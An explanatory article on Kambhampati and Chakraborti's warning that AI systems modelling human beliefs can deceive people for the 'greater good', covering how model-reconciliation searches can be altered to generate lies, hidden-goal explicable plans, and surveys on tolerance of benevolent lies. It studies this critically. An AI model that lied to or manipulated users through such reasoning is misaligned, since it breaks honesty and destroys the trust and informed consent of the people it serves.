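# Kambhampati's warning that AI systems which model human minds can manipulate people

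## What did Kambhampati warn about?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs work out how to reach a goal through a sequence of actions. From 2016 to 2018 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. Much of his group's research concerns human-aware AI, which is designed to work with people by considering what they believe, want and expect. Such a system keeps an estimate of its partner's beliefs so that it can help and explain itself. Since 2018 Kambhampati and Tathagata Chakraborti, then his doctoral student and later a researcher at IBM, have warned that the system can use the same estimate to deceive or manipulate its partner. They say this can happen even in a cooperative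 team, where the machine has no hostile purpose and its designers have specified its goal correctly.

### Models of a partner's mind

People who work together form rough pictures of each other's aims and abilities. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, and most children develop it early. In the Sally-Anne test, a child passes by predicting that a doll will look for an object where she left it, although someone moved it while she was away. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, the magazine version of his AAAI presidential address, Kambhampati (2020) argued that a machine needs a similar capacity to be a good partner. He observed that AI's best-known successes had either operated far from people, like the Mars rovers, or played against them, like the chess program Deep Blue.

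Some evidence that AI systems need to model the people they work with comes from Kambhampati's collaboration with Nancy Cooke, who studies human teams. The slides of his talk include an experiment in which 50 pairs of people did a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft, with one person playing the robot and the other its operator. Operators felt a heavier workload when the "robot" was unaware of the difficulties they faced, and pairs that shared mental models and could talk in ordinary language behaved more stably than the rest. Because a person played the robot, the experiment tested teamwork between humans. It indicates what a machine without a model of its human partner would lack, but not how much an artificial model would help.

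Kambhampati's notation distinguishes what the machine treats as true from what the person thinks the machine treats as true. The robot's model, M^R, covers the task and the machine's own abilities and goals. The human's model of the robot, M_h^R, is the person's belief about those same things. Suppose a navigation service has data showing that a bridge is shut, so the closure is part of M^R. A driver has not heard about the closure and assumes that the service is looking for her quickest way home. The bridge is open in her M_h^R, so an instruction to use the next crossing will look to her like a mistake.

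The service cannot access M_h^R directly, so it must estimate it. With a good estimate, it can predict that she will be puzzled and mention the closure before she asks. Kambhampati treats explanation in general as a change to M_h^R that makes the machine's decision look right, a process he calls model reconciliation. The machine must also estimate the person's own goals and abilities so that it can offer help or keep out of her way.

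### The texts and the place of the warning in them

Chakraborti and Kambhampati first described the danger in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* in January 2018. Kambhampati gave his AAAI address in New Orleans the next month. In January 2019, he and Chakraborti presented *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a revision of the 2018 paper, at a conference on AI, ethics and society. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, which gives a formal account of how a machine could compute a lie, followed in July at the explainable-planning workshop of ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. Kambhampati released a written version of his address that October, and *AI Magazine* printed it in autumn 2020.

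Kambhampati's warning is a brief caveat in an address that argues for building AI systems that model human minds. The magazine version runs from page 3 to page 17, including references. Its section on ethics is three paragraphs long, and only the last deals with manipulation through mental models. In the talk, he covered the ethical questions in one slide. He described his "primary aim" as a call for more work on human-aware AI, and he expected such work to make the public more willing to accept AI.

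The full argument appears in Kambhampati's papers with Chakraborti, and it is partly a confession. In the last paragraph of the 2018 paper, Chakraborti switches to the first person and notes that every case in it comes, with slight modifications, from algorithms he had developed with good intentions as a student.

Kambhampati later gave a sharper warning in a newspaper column for The Hill, *Will Artificial Intel get along with us?*. He wrote that machines able to manipulate mental models could produce "head fakes" that would "make today's deep fakes tame by comparison". In sport, a head fake is a feint that sends an opponent the wrong way. Kambhampati used the term for manipulation that works on what a particular person believes, whereas a deep fake falsifies a picture or a voice. AI Foundation (2021), a company developing AI companions with social skills, publicised the column that February,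 when Kambhampati was its chief AI officer. He reused the passage in the preface to his group's book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2022).

The comparison with deep fakes is a forecast, and the preface offers little evidence for it. The closest real example it gives is the micro-targeting of social media users, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a weaponised form of the same manipulation. They suggest that people would be more guarded if they realised the platforms were profiling them. The 2018 argument is more unusual because it concerns machines that act in the user's interest, whereas micro-targeting serves whoever pays for it.

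### The argument

Kambhampati's warning starts from the premise that a machine must estimate what its partner believes in order to help. Without that estimate, it cannot identify which facts the partner is missing, so it cannot choose a useful remark or explanation.

To choose a remark, a machine that models a person's mind has to predict how each option would change the person's beliefs and what the person would then do. That prediction doesn't depend on whether the remark is true, so the model works equally well for falsehoods. In *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, from his university's ASU News, Kambhampati said, "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it". He joked that he had been ecstatic when his child first lied, because lying was a sure sign of intelligence.

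Few researchers dispute this step. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists theory of mind among the capabilities that make deception possible and notes that it supports both coordination and manipulation. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method for training agents to influence what observers believe. Its discussion of risks notes that the method could improve teamwork between humans and robots, but that someone could also use it to train agents that systematically deceive people.

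The third step matters most to the argument. A machine that optimises a team's result compares the available actions by what they achieve, and a false statement will sometimes achieve the most. Suppose, in the navigation example, that the bridge is open. Crossing it takes ten minutes when half of the evening's drivers use it and forty when all of them do, while the detour always takes twenty. If the service tells everyone the truth about the traffic, drivers will keep choosing the bridge until it is as slow as the detour, and everyone will need twenty minutes. If it tells half of them that the bridge is shut, those drivers will still need twenty minutes but the others will need only ten, so nobody is worse off. No true message does as well unless enough drivers agree to take the detour for the sake of the rest.

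Chakraborti and Kambhampati give several reasons to expect such cases. In the 2018 paper, they say that the machine may have more information or computing power than its partner. Limited communication may keep it from conveying the truth, and even when it could, a lie may be shorter and therefore preferable on utilitarian grounds. People may also find a lie easier to accept. Human teams face the same temptations, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati remark that while a human teammate may feel bad about lying, an artificial one has no reason to if its only goal is the team's effectiveness.

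These premises imply that an AI system can manipulate people without malice and without misunderstanding its goal. The navigation service gains nothing for itself, and the drivers would endorse its goal of minimizing total driving time.

The premises establish only that deception is possible, provided that false statements are among the options the machine compares. In a planning program, the programmer decides whether they are. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that deception of this sort "has to be explicitly programmed" and is no accident, and that a designer would need some motive, such as better team performance. In their January 2019 paper, they describe models as misused, as opposed to misspecified. So a machine without malice may still lie because a person deliberately chose to let it. The condition is less reassuring for language models, which can compose any sentence. In *Trilemma*,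 Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents staff a project for their users and told them to keep private what the users had shared privately. Many of the agents made false or misleading claims, although they had not been instructed to deceive anyone.

Kambhampati's examples do not all fit the argument equally well. The best is a personal assistant that has a good mental model of its user and tells her white lies to get her to eat healthily. It might say that the ice cream has run out. The assistant is working toward her own goal of being healthy, and it uses its model of her beliefs to choose a lie she will accept. The slides also include automated negotiators that misrepresent their intentions for material advantage. These agents model the other party too, but they use the model against him, so they illustrate the ordinary danger of deception by an opponent.

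His other example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. By Kambhampati's account, its first users took it for a real doctor and confided in it, which led its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to abort the project. ELIZA had no model of anybody's mind and worked largely by repeating its users' phrases back to them. The episode therefore supports a different claim that Kambhampati also makes, that people readily attribute human qualities to a machine when it seems social or emotional. That tendency would make a manipulative machine more effective, but it also means that a program can mislead people without modelling their minds, as his main argument assumes it would.

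### Is it "more than just a value alignment problem"?

The 2018 paper and its revision both include a section titled "More than just a Value Alignment Problem". Chakraborti and Kambhampati use "value alignment" to mean the problem of machines that behave badly because someone has misspecified or misunderstood what a task is for. One proposed remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. The two researchers call their own concern "somewhat orthogonal" to value alignment. They argue that a lie for the greater good can arise when the team's values or goals are precisely defined, so the problem calls for "a collective reckoning of the ethics" of how humans and machines deal with each other, which new algorithms will not provide.

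They also raise difficulties for inverse reinforcement learning. Most real situations involve several people whose values conflict, observed behaviour doesn't clearly reveal what produced it, and a company may build a product to maximise its own profit. These are fair reasons to think alignment is hard, but not to think that lying for the greater good is a separate problem.

An obvious objection to the claim of separateness is that a goal that gives honesty no weight when people care about honesty is misspecified, and a machine that lies in pursuit of it is a standard case of misalignment. The drivers in the example want to get home quickly, but they also want a navigation service whose statements they can rely on, and total driving time leaves that out. Honesty can be defined clearly enough to write down. *Truthful AI* (2021), a study of standards for what AI systems say, calls a system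 honest if it never contradicts its own beliefs. For systems whose beliefs are hard to identify, it defines a lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati partly support the objection in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, where they concede that deception is hard to justify over a long relationship without well-defined utilities that can model trust. This comes close to saying that the team's stated goal was incomplete.

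The designers have stated the team's goal exactly and the machine has understood it, but nobody has decided when a machine may mislead people for their own good. A machine that was better at inferring goals would not settle this. If it studied human behaviour, it would find people telling white lies all the time, which Kambhampati described to ASU News as a social lubricant. It could not infer from this whether people would accept white lies from a machine. Asking people does not settle the question either, since the 147 people whom Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed split into opposing camps.

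Adding honesty to a machine's goal prevents lies only if honesty is given enough weight. Suppose the machine maximises V − λL, where V is the team's result, L is the number of lies the machine tells, and λ (lambda) is the weight its designers give to honesty. In the original argument, λ is zero. With a thousand drivers, telling 500 lies about the bridge saves 5,000 minutes compared with telling the truth, or ten minutes per lie. If the service must choose between those 500 lies and none, it will lie if λ is below ten minutes and tell the truth if λ is above ten. Only an absolute ban prevents lying however large the gain, and in a rescue the gain might be a life. Designers who add honesty to the goal therefore still have to decide how much weight to give it, and they can't work out the right weight from the facts of traffic or rescue work.

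Whether this problem is "more than" value alignment depends on how broadly one defines alignment. If it means getting the task's goal right, Chakraborti and Kambhampati are correct that an aligned machine can still manipulate people. If it covers everything that people value in their dealings with a machine, the benevolent lie is a case of misalignment, and the title of their section overstates the point. Under either definition, someone has to choose λ, and that choice is the ethical decision they were asking for.

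The later book does not give this warning. Sreedharan and colleagues ask for systems that have an "overarching goal of beneficence to us" and understand people's mental models without exploiting them "with intent to cause harm". An assistant that lies about the ice cream meets both conditions. The preface's only comment on white lies is that it is unclear whether people want AI to tell them.

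## How can a method for explaining decisions produce lies?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati based their claim about lying on a program that Kambhampati's group had already built. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) described a search that finds the facts a puzzled person is missing. Its explanations were always true according to the machine's own model, because the search could only correct the person's model, not add falsehoods to it. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati lifted the restrictions on the search one at a time and examined what it would produce.

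### Explaining a plan by changing a model

In automated planning, a model is a list of statements describing the starting situation, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan would fail according to M. Because cost depends on the model, the lowest-cost plan in M^R can look wasteful or even impossible in M_h^R.

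In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's running example, a man called Dave supervises a search robot from outside a building. He asks it for a photo of the swimming pool. His blueprint shows a door leading from the engine room towards the pool, but the robot sends him a plan that goes the long way round, through the pump and fan room. The blueprint is out of date, because rubble now blocks several routes and collapsed walls have opened others. The detour is now the best plan, but Dave doesn't know that, and he asks why the robot isn't taking a direct path. The direct path is his foil, the alternative he expected.

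Model reconciliation takes three inputs: M^R, M_h^R and a plan π that is the cheapest in M^R. It looks for a set of changes ε to the person's model such that

C(π, M_h^R + ε) = the lowest cost of any plan in M_h^R + ε.

The search starts from Dave's model and corrects one difference at a time, either by adding a statement that only the robot's model contains or by deleting one that only Dave's contains. After each correction, a planner finds the optimal plan in the new model. If that plan is better than π, Dave still has a better foil, so the search continues, trying all single corrections before any pairs. It stops when no foil is better than π.

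The result is a minimally complete explanation, the shortest set of corrections that makes the plan look best. "Complete" means that it rules out every alternative Dave could think of, including those he hasn't mentioned. In the pool example, Dave has to be told about rubble in two places. If he knew about only one, he would still think another route was better. If a person names particular foils, the program only has to rule out those, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this can make the explanation shorter.

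Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested such explanations in a game with 27 players. Each player saw 12 maps and judged whether a robot's route was the best one. Players could give up a few points for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. Those who asked for one usually judged the route correctly, which showed that people can use corrections to a map. All the changes were true, so the game did not test whether players would notice false ones.

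In a separate experiment, people wrote the explanations themselves. Most of the 12 people with no limit on length listed every difference between the two maps. Another 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore explain as the program does, but these volunteers did so mainly when asked to be brief.

### Explanations that later facts can undo

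Later that day, Dave notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to tell him that rubble blocks that route too. Its first explanation was true and complete when the robot gave it, but was no longer sufficient once Dave learned another true fact.

A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the shortest explanation that keeps the plan looking best whatever else the person later learns about the machine's model. To find one, the program searches in the opposite direction, from M^R towards M_h^R. It looks for the largest set of misconceptions it can leave in place such that the plan still looks best no matter which of them the person later corrects. The explanation consists of all the other differences between the two models. In Dave's case it also has two parts, so the robot could have spared him the second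 question by mentioning a different pair of rubble piles, without making the explanation longer.

A monotonic explanation, one that later facts can't undermine, is often longer. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm makes it crouch automatically. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and it is enough to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. The monotonic explanation has two statements, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one.

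The group also tested both searches on a standard block-stacking problem, after deleting ten statements at random from the person's model. Across four versions of the problem, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three statements, and the monotonic ones contained three to five.

### Removing the requirement of truth

The 2017 paper ended with a warning that its program could deceive people if explanations no longer had to agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati worked out how, first by lifting the restriction that every change must move the person's model towards M^R. The program can then delete statements from Dave's model even if they are true. For example, the robot can tell him that there is no door between the engine room and the pool and that his map must be wrong. This one deletion rules out every better route, which would take two statements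 if the robot told the truth.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission. The phrase usually suggests keeping quiet, but here the robot denies the existence of a door that is in its own model. The lie works because Dave knows about the door but not about the rubble that makes it irrelevant. The robot can either tell him about the rubble or convince him that the door doesn't exist.

A lie of omission is possible only under certain conditions, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati define by imagining a listener who starts with an empty model. A minimally complete explanation would give this listener just enough statements to make the plan look best, and a monotonic one would give enough to keep it looking best whatever else the listener learned. By their account, a lie of omission exists only if the real person's model falls between those two. Such a person knows enough to accept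 the plan but also knows something true that makes it no longer look best.

The next restriction dropped was the rule that the program may not make things up. A lie of commission adds a statement that is not in M^R, for example that rubble blocks the door. This too takes only one update. The boundary between the two kinds of lie depends partly on notation. Calling the door blocked is a lie of omission if the model records clear passages, because it deletes a statement, but a lie of commission if the model records rubble, because it adds one.

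A program can also lie about things that are in neither model. In one version of the scene, the robot tells Dave to flee because there is a Wumpus near the door. The Wumpus is a monster from a grid game used in AI textbooks, and Dave, "who happens to be a planning person", believes in it. To invent such things, a program needs a source of plausible material. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggested borrowing a method from story-writing software, which extends a planning model with related words and opposites from a dictionary database. Sreedharan and colleagues later suggested large language models as another source.

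In all these versions the lie supports a sound decision. Dave is right to accept the detour, although his reason for accepting it is false. The last restriction removed was that the plan must be the best one in M^R. Without it, the method becomes the "persuasion process", which takes only M_h^R and a plan and returns a model in which that plan looks best. If the robot had taken the detour because of a planning error, or to serve a purpose of its own, the story about the blocked door would justify it equally well. The process has no access to M^R, so it cannot check whether a statement is true and would produce a true explanation only by coincidence.

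A newer technique may make it easier for a programmer to remove these restrictions without noticing. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) describe programs that learn to predict which information will make a decision acceptable to a person, without keeping an explicit copy of her model. They warn that such explanations "may no longer be true" and may simply be whatever users find satisfying. In the version they describe, however, the program still chooses from information about its own model. It could mislead by what it selects, but it would state falsehoods only if a designer supplied them.

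### How much harder is it to lie?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that telling the truth is computationally easier than lying. If two models contain 20 statements each and share 18, each has two that the other lacks. A search for a truthful explanation only involves choosing which of these four differences to correct. A search for lies can also change the 18 shared statements. The number of models it might have to test depends on how one defines the space of possible models.

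| Models the search may consider | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Truthful corrections of the person's model | 2^4 = 16 |
| Any selection of statements from M^R alone, or from M_h^R alone (a footnote in the workshop paper) | 2^20 + 2^20 − 2^18 = 1,835,008 |
| Any selection from the 22 distinct statements | 2^22 = 4,194,304 |
| The bound in the paper's main text | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion |

The paper's two figures don't match. The bound in the main text is valid but loose, because it counts the shared statements twice. The space in the footnote is too small because it leaves out every model that combines a statement found only in M^R with one found only in M_h^R. A person who has learned one new fact but kept an old misconception has such a model, as do nine of the 16 truthful candidates. The third row of the table avoids both problems. By any of these counts, far more models are available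 when lying than when telling the truth.

The size of the space matters because the program must solve a planning problem for each candidate. Even a search limited to truthful explanations slows down quickly as the differences between the models increase. In the 2017 tests, finding a minimally complete explanation of one block-stacking plan took 18 seconds when the models differed in three statements and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

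But these counts describe the worst case, in which the program has to test everything. A search that tries small changes first can find a short lie much sooner. In the example above, only 22 single changes are possible, so the program would find a one-statement lie within 22 tests. It would find a two-statement true explanation within ten, since there are four single corrections and six pairs. The lie takes roughly twice as many tests as the truth, rather than a hundred thousand times as many. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak safeguard when a short lie is available, as in Dave's case, and a stronger one when only a long lie would work.

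### Misleading people without saying anything false

A machine can choose the plan the person expects instead of explaining an unexpected one. Such a plan is called explicable, meaning that it is optimal or near-optimal in M_h^R. For the robot, this means climbing over the rubble along the direct route. Dave sees what he expected, so he asks no questions and never learns about the rubble.

The machine avoids having to explain itself by following a worse plan. In the 2018 game, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about two and a half statements of explanation. The explicable plans needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. The two averages come from different sets of maps, so they can be compared only roughly.

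An explicable plan matches the actions a person expects, but the machine may have other reasons for taking them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suppose that the robot's real goal is to relax by the pool after a day of searching through rubble. The best route for that is also the route for taking a photo, so Dave sees the robot do exactly what he asked for and has no reason to suspect another goal. The robot deceives him without changing M_h^R or saying anything, so a rule that the machine may only make true statements would not prevent this kind of deception.

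True explanations can also leave people with false beliefs. A minimally complete explanation corrects only what it must, so Dave will base his later decisions on a map that is still partly wrong. In the block-stacking tests, the person's model differed from the planner's in ten places, so an explanation of two or three statements left seven or eight misconceptions in place. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that deception has to be programmed, but they make an exception for these omissions, because a program that looks for the shortest explanation will leave information out without being programmed to deceive.

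People leave things out of explanations too, and a complete account would often be useless. In the paper's last scene, Dave demands the whole truth, and hours later the robot is still listing piles of rubble. Some selection is unavoidable, but a program can select in ways that are hard to defend. One later version of model reconciliation asks the person questions to learn what she knows. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that it could use the gaps it finds to shorten its explanations instead of filling them. They find this worrying but "perfectly legitimate" by the usual standards for a good explanation, which are that it be relevant, brief and suited to the listener. A machine can meet all three while relying on the listener's mistakes.

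### What the method assumes about the listener

Dave is fictional, but Cates and Sreedharan used this method to generate lies and tested them on people (*Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, 2026). How well the method would work in ordinary use depends on whether several simplifying assumptions hold, most of which it also makes when generating true explanations.

One assumption is that the machine knows M_h^R. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) made this assumption openly so that they could concentrate on the search. Later programs work with a set of possible models or estimate the person's model from the foil she proposes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes model reconciliation as a continuing theme in research on explainable planning. But *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026)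 calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that help people with daily tasks, because users can't be expected to spell out everything they believe. A poor estimate is especially dangerous when the robot lies. If Dave had walked through the engine-room door that morning, he would know at once that the robot's denial was false, whereas an unnecessary true statement would only tell him something he already knew.

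The method also assumes that the listener believes each update and changes no other beliefs. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, found that people tend to change more. In one experiment they gave 60 people a set of everyday statements, a new fact that contradicted them and an explanation of the conflict. In about 85 per cent of the revisions the researchers could classify, participants gave up or altered a general rule, or changed several statements, when dropping one particular fact would have been enough. By analogy, Dave might react to the news about the missing door by distrusting the whole blueprint, and the robot's next prediction about him would then be wrong. The experiment did not test whether people believe explanations, because the researchers told participants the explanations came from a trustworthy source.

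Dave must also be a perfect planner, able to find the best plan in whatever model he holds, but real people often fall short of this. In the 2018 game, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. Imperfect planning can help a deceiver, because someone who would never have spotted the better route doesn't need a lie to accept the worse one. It can also hinder a deceiver, because a person who can't follow the reasoning may remain suspicious of a lie that ought to satisfy her.

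The machine's own model may also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues mention faulty sensors and overlooked factors as possible causes, and suggest that people might judge a mistaken machine more harshly if it had also lied. A lie also makes errors harder to catch. Their book describes RADAR, a planning assistant for emergency commanders, which told a user that he had to alert the fire chief before sending out either rescuers or large fire engines. He agreed about the rescuers but not the fire engines, and the program revised its plan. He could correct it because it had given its actual reasons. If the robot's information about the rubble were out of date, Dave could not correct it by discussing a door that the robot had falsely said was missing.

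Finally, the search counts the length of an explanation but not the damage to trust if the person discovers a lie. In the pool example, lying saves one statement. If Dave has a probability p of discovering the lie, and the lost trust is as bad as making T extra statements, lying is worse whenever pT is greater than one. With a one in ten chance of discovery, that means any T above ten. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, later built a planner in which trust rises and falls over repeated tasks and determines how often a supervisor checks on the robot. They used it to decide when a robot should explain itself or behave as expected, but did not apply it to lies.

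## When do people accept being misled for a good end?

How much trust people lose when they discover a lie depends partly on whether they thought such lies acceptable to begin with. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks, whether they found such lies acceptable. Each participant received a dollar. The participants imagined searching one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. They saw a blueprint showing two members of the search team and read about three ways one might mislead the other.

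One group of 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and a third group of 48 imagined misleading a robot. All three groups used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements that began "It is fine to provide this untrue information" and gave a reason, such as better team performance.

### Three ways to mislead a teammate

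The first case was belief shaping, which means changing what a person does by acting on their beliefs instead of on the physical world. The searcher doesn't know where her teammate is heading, and communication is limited. She falsely reports that an area is "already explored and is all clear". Her teammate moves to the right and leaves the upper half of the floor to her.

When a teammate asks the searcher about her roundabout route here, she tells the same white lie the robot told Dave about the blocked door, because it is shorter than the truth.

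In the remaining case, the searcher says nothing. She needs to get through a locked door but has no key, so she blocks her teammate's other path. He has to unlock the door, which lets her go through. He ends up with a longer route and doesn't know why. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this stigmergy, which means coordinating by changing shared surroundings instead of sending messages.

After each case, the participants answered again on the assumption that a replay of the search would probably reveal the deception to the teammate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati reported these patterns:

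| Case | Discovery not mentioned | Teammate likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Split for and against, much the same in all three groups | Little change |
| White lie about the door | Leaning towards approval; about 60% approved of deceiving a robot | Approval disappeared, except for deceiving a robot |
| Blocking the path | Divided when a person misled a person; more support when a robot did it; about 60% approved of doing it to a robot | Support fell, but was still highest for doing it to a robot |

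Participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, which was that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation and about 20 points higher when a robot received it. People seem to mind being misled about the building more than being misled about how someone reached a decision.

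Across all the questions, opinion divided into two camps. People gave much the same answers about deceiving a human whether the deceiver was a person or a robot, while approval of deceiving a robot was about ten points higher. However, they were more tolerant of path-blocking when a robot did it than when a person did. Chakraborti and Kambhampati thought this was most likely because people made allowances for what a robot can't do by itself.

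### What the survey can support

The groups are small, so the percentages are rough. If 60 per cent of 48 people approve, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. A ten-point difference between two such groups on a single question could easily be due to chance. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe no statistical tests. In their 2018 paper they called the support for blocking a robot's path "significantly positive", but in the 2019 revision they called it only "relatively more positive".

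The summary that most participants were "more or less positive or neutral" combines two different answers. On belief shaping, the median response was neutral, so neither supporters nor opponents were a majority. Because of the neutral answers, most participants didn't object to belief shaping, but most didn't approve of it either.

The wording is also a problem. The path-blocking questions ask whether it is fine to provide "this untrue information", although the searcher provides none, so some participants may have been judging the blocked path and others a lie that she never told. The statements also present the benefit as a fact, whereas a real searcher would have to guess. If she sent the false "all clear" and was then delayed, victims could still be in an area that her teammate believed someone had searched. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledged that the thought experiment was abstract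 and suggested repeating it with higher stakes, such as lives saved.

A larger gap is that the researchers did not ask participants whether they would accept being misled themselves. Kambhampati nevertheless told ASU News, "We got a sense of when people are willing to be told white lies." Sreedharan and colleagues also cite the survey as evidence that lay users seem open to deceptive agents when the team is sure to benefit. The survey supports only the narrower claim that many people would tell such a lie, or let a robot tell it to somebody else.

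The answers about discovery are evidence against the broader reading. If participants had expected a human teammate to welcome the white lie, the replay should have made little difference. But approval disappeared, which suggests that they expected him to mind, or at least that they didn't want to answer for the lie. This explanation doesn't fit belief shaping, since opinion on it hardly changed, and the survey doesn't explain the difference.

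### Later surveys

Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, asked people to imagine being the target. Participants read five stories about deception at work, involving a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was either a human or an AI, and it acted for the participant's benefit or against the participant's interests, or the deception involved only strangers. Taraz and colleagues found AI agents already misleading others on their users' behalf.

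Participants rated how morally permissible the deception was from zero to ten. Average ratings for AI and human deceivers differed by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.18, so any real difference is probably less than half a point. This agrees with the earlier finding that people judge human and robot deceivers alike, but with 424 participants instead of about a hundred. Neither the targets' nor the beneficiaries' ratings differed significantly from those of participants who read about strangers.

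However, these were not benevolent lies in Kambhampati's sense. The marketing machine, for example, never states a falsehood, but it makes money for its employer by designing offers around many people's belief that a quarter is more than a third. The result shows that people don't hold an AI to a stricter standard than a human in the same job, but not that they would let it mislead them for their own good. Participants also assigned about half a point less responsibility to whoever benefited when the deceiver was an AI, which could tempt people to delegate lies to machines.

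Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people on Mechanical Turk, but only 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also used Mechanical Turk but do not mention any attention checks.

The purpose of a deception seems to matter more than who carries it out. Rosero and colleagues (2024) gave 498 people one of three stories about a deceptive robot in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, and asked them to rate the robot's behavior from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). A robot that let an elderly woman believe her dead husband was alive scored 22.7 on average. A shop robot that pretended to feel pain while moving a heavy object scored −39.3, and a housekeeping robot that secretly recorded guests in a rented home scored −74.6.

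Most of those who gave a recognisable justification for the lie to the widow said that it prevented harm, and others said that it spared her feelings. Opinion still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points around a mildly positive average. Rosero and colleagues chose the stories to represent three types of deception: lying about the world, faking an inner state and hiding an ability. But each type appeared in only one story, and the stories also differed in whom the deception served. One concerned the widow's feelings, while in another the recording served the owner of the house. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the type of deception from the effect of its purpose. Participants were also judging on the widow's behalf, as the earlier participants had judged on a teammate's behalf.

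Evidence from people who have received misleading answers is harder to interpret. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users who reported such answers. After receiving them, 54.1 per cent carried on using ChatGPT, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent stopped. But a person may keep using a convenient tool without approving of its faults, and the most common complaints were about oversimplified and outdated answers, which are not lies. About half of the users held the designers responsible, and 21 per cent blamed ChatGPT itself.

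Attitudes can also shift quickly. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an experiment in which a brief negotiation with a tough computer agent made people more willing to endorse deceptive tactics, even though the agent had not deceived them. A designer who uses a single survey to decide which lies people will tolerate might be relying on a temporary attitude.

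### The comparison with doctors

Because surveys can only report opinions, Chakraborti and Kambhampati also looked for guidance in medicine. They describe the doctor-patient relationship as perhaps the only human relationship in which people have considered white lies useful or even necessary. The Hippocratic *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text on how physicians should behave, recommends "concealing most things from the patient while you are attending to him", on the grounds that many patients have taken a turn for the worse after learning about their condition. The 19th-century American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes likewise thought a patient should receive only as much truth as was good for him.

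A doctor who misleads a patient for the patient's own good is like a machine that knows more than its partner and decides how much to tell her. The comparison doesn't cover lies that doctors tell to hide their own mistakes, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati set aside. They admit that their own position on robots is "similarly patronizing".

Placebos are the strongest medical case for deception, because a treatment with no active ingredient can relieve symptoms when the patient believes in it. The ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite allows placebos only in rare cases, when the condition is known to respond well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription.

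Even then, the practice can undermine itself. A placebo depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, which weakens as people learn that doctors prescribe placebos. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm", in which deceptions that may each look harmless together destroy the trust they depend on. The navigation service that lied about the bridge would run the same risk, because drivers who learned that some closure notices were false might ignore a real one.

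Deception also makes it unclear what a patient has agreed to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite an English case from 1767 in which a court held surgeons liable for rebreaking a patient's healing leg without his consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon was held liable for failing to mention a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that when deception has led to failed treatment, courts have almost always ruled against the doctor for lack of proper consent. Support for deceiving patients has fallen among both doctors and patients.

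They think the analogy is limited because patients know that the relationship is unequal and understand their part in it. A patient accepts some dependence on the doctor and expects it to end when she recovers. People who work with machines generally have no such understanding and no similar point at which they expect their dependence to end.

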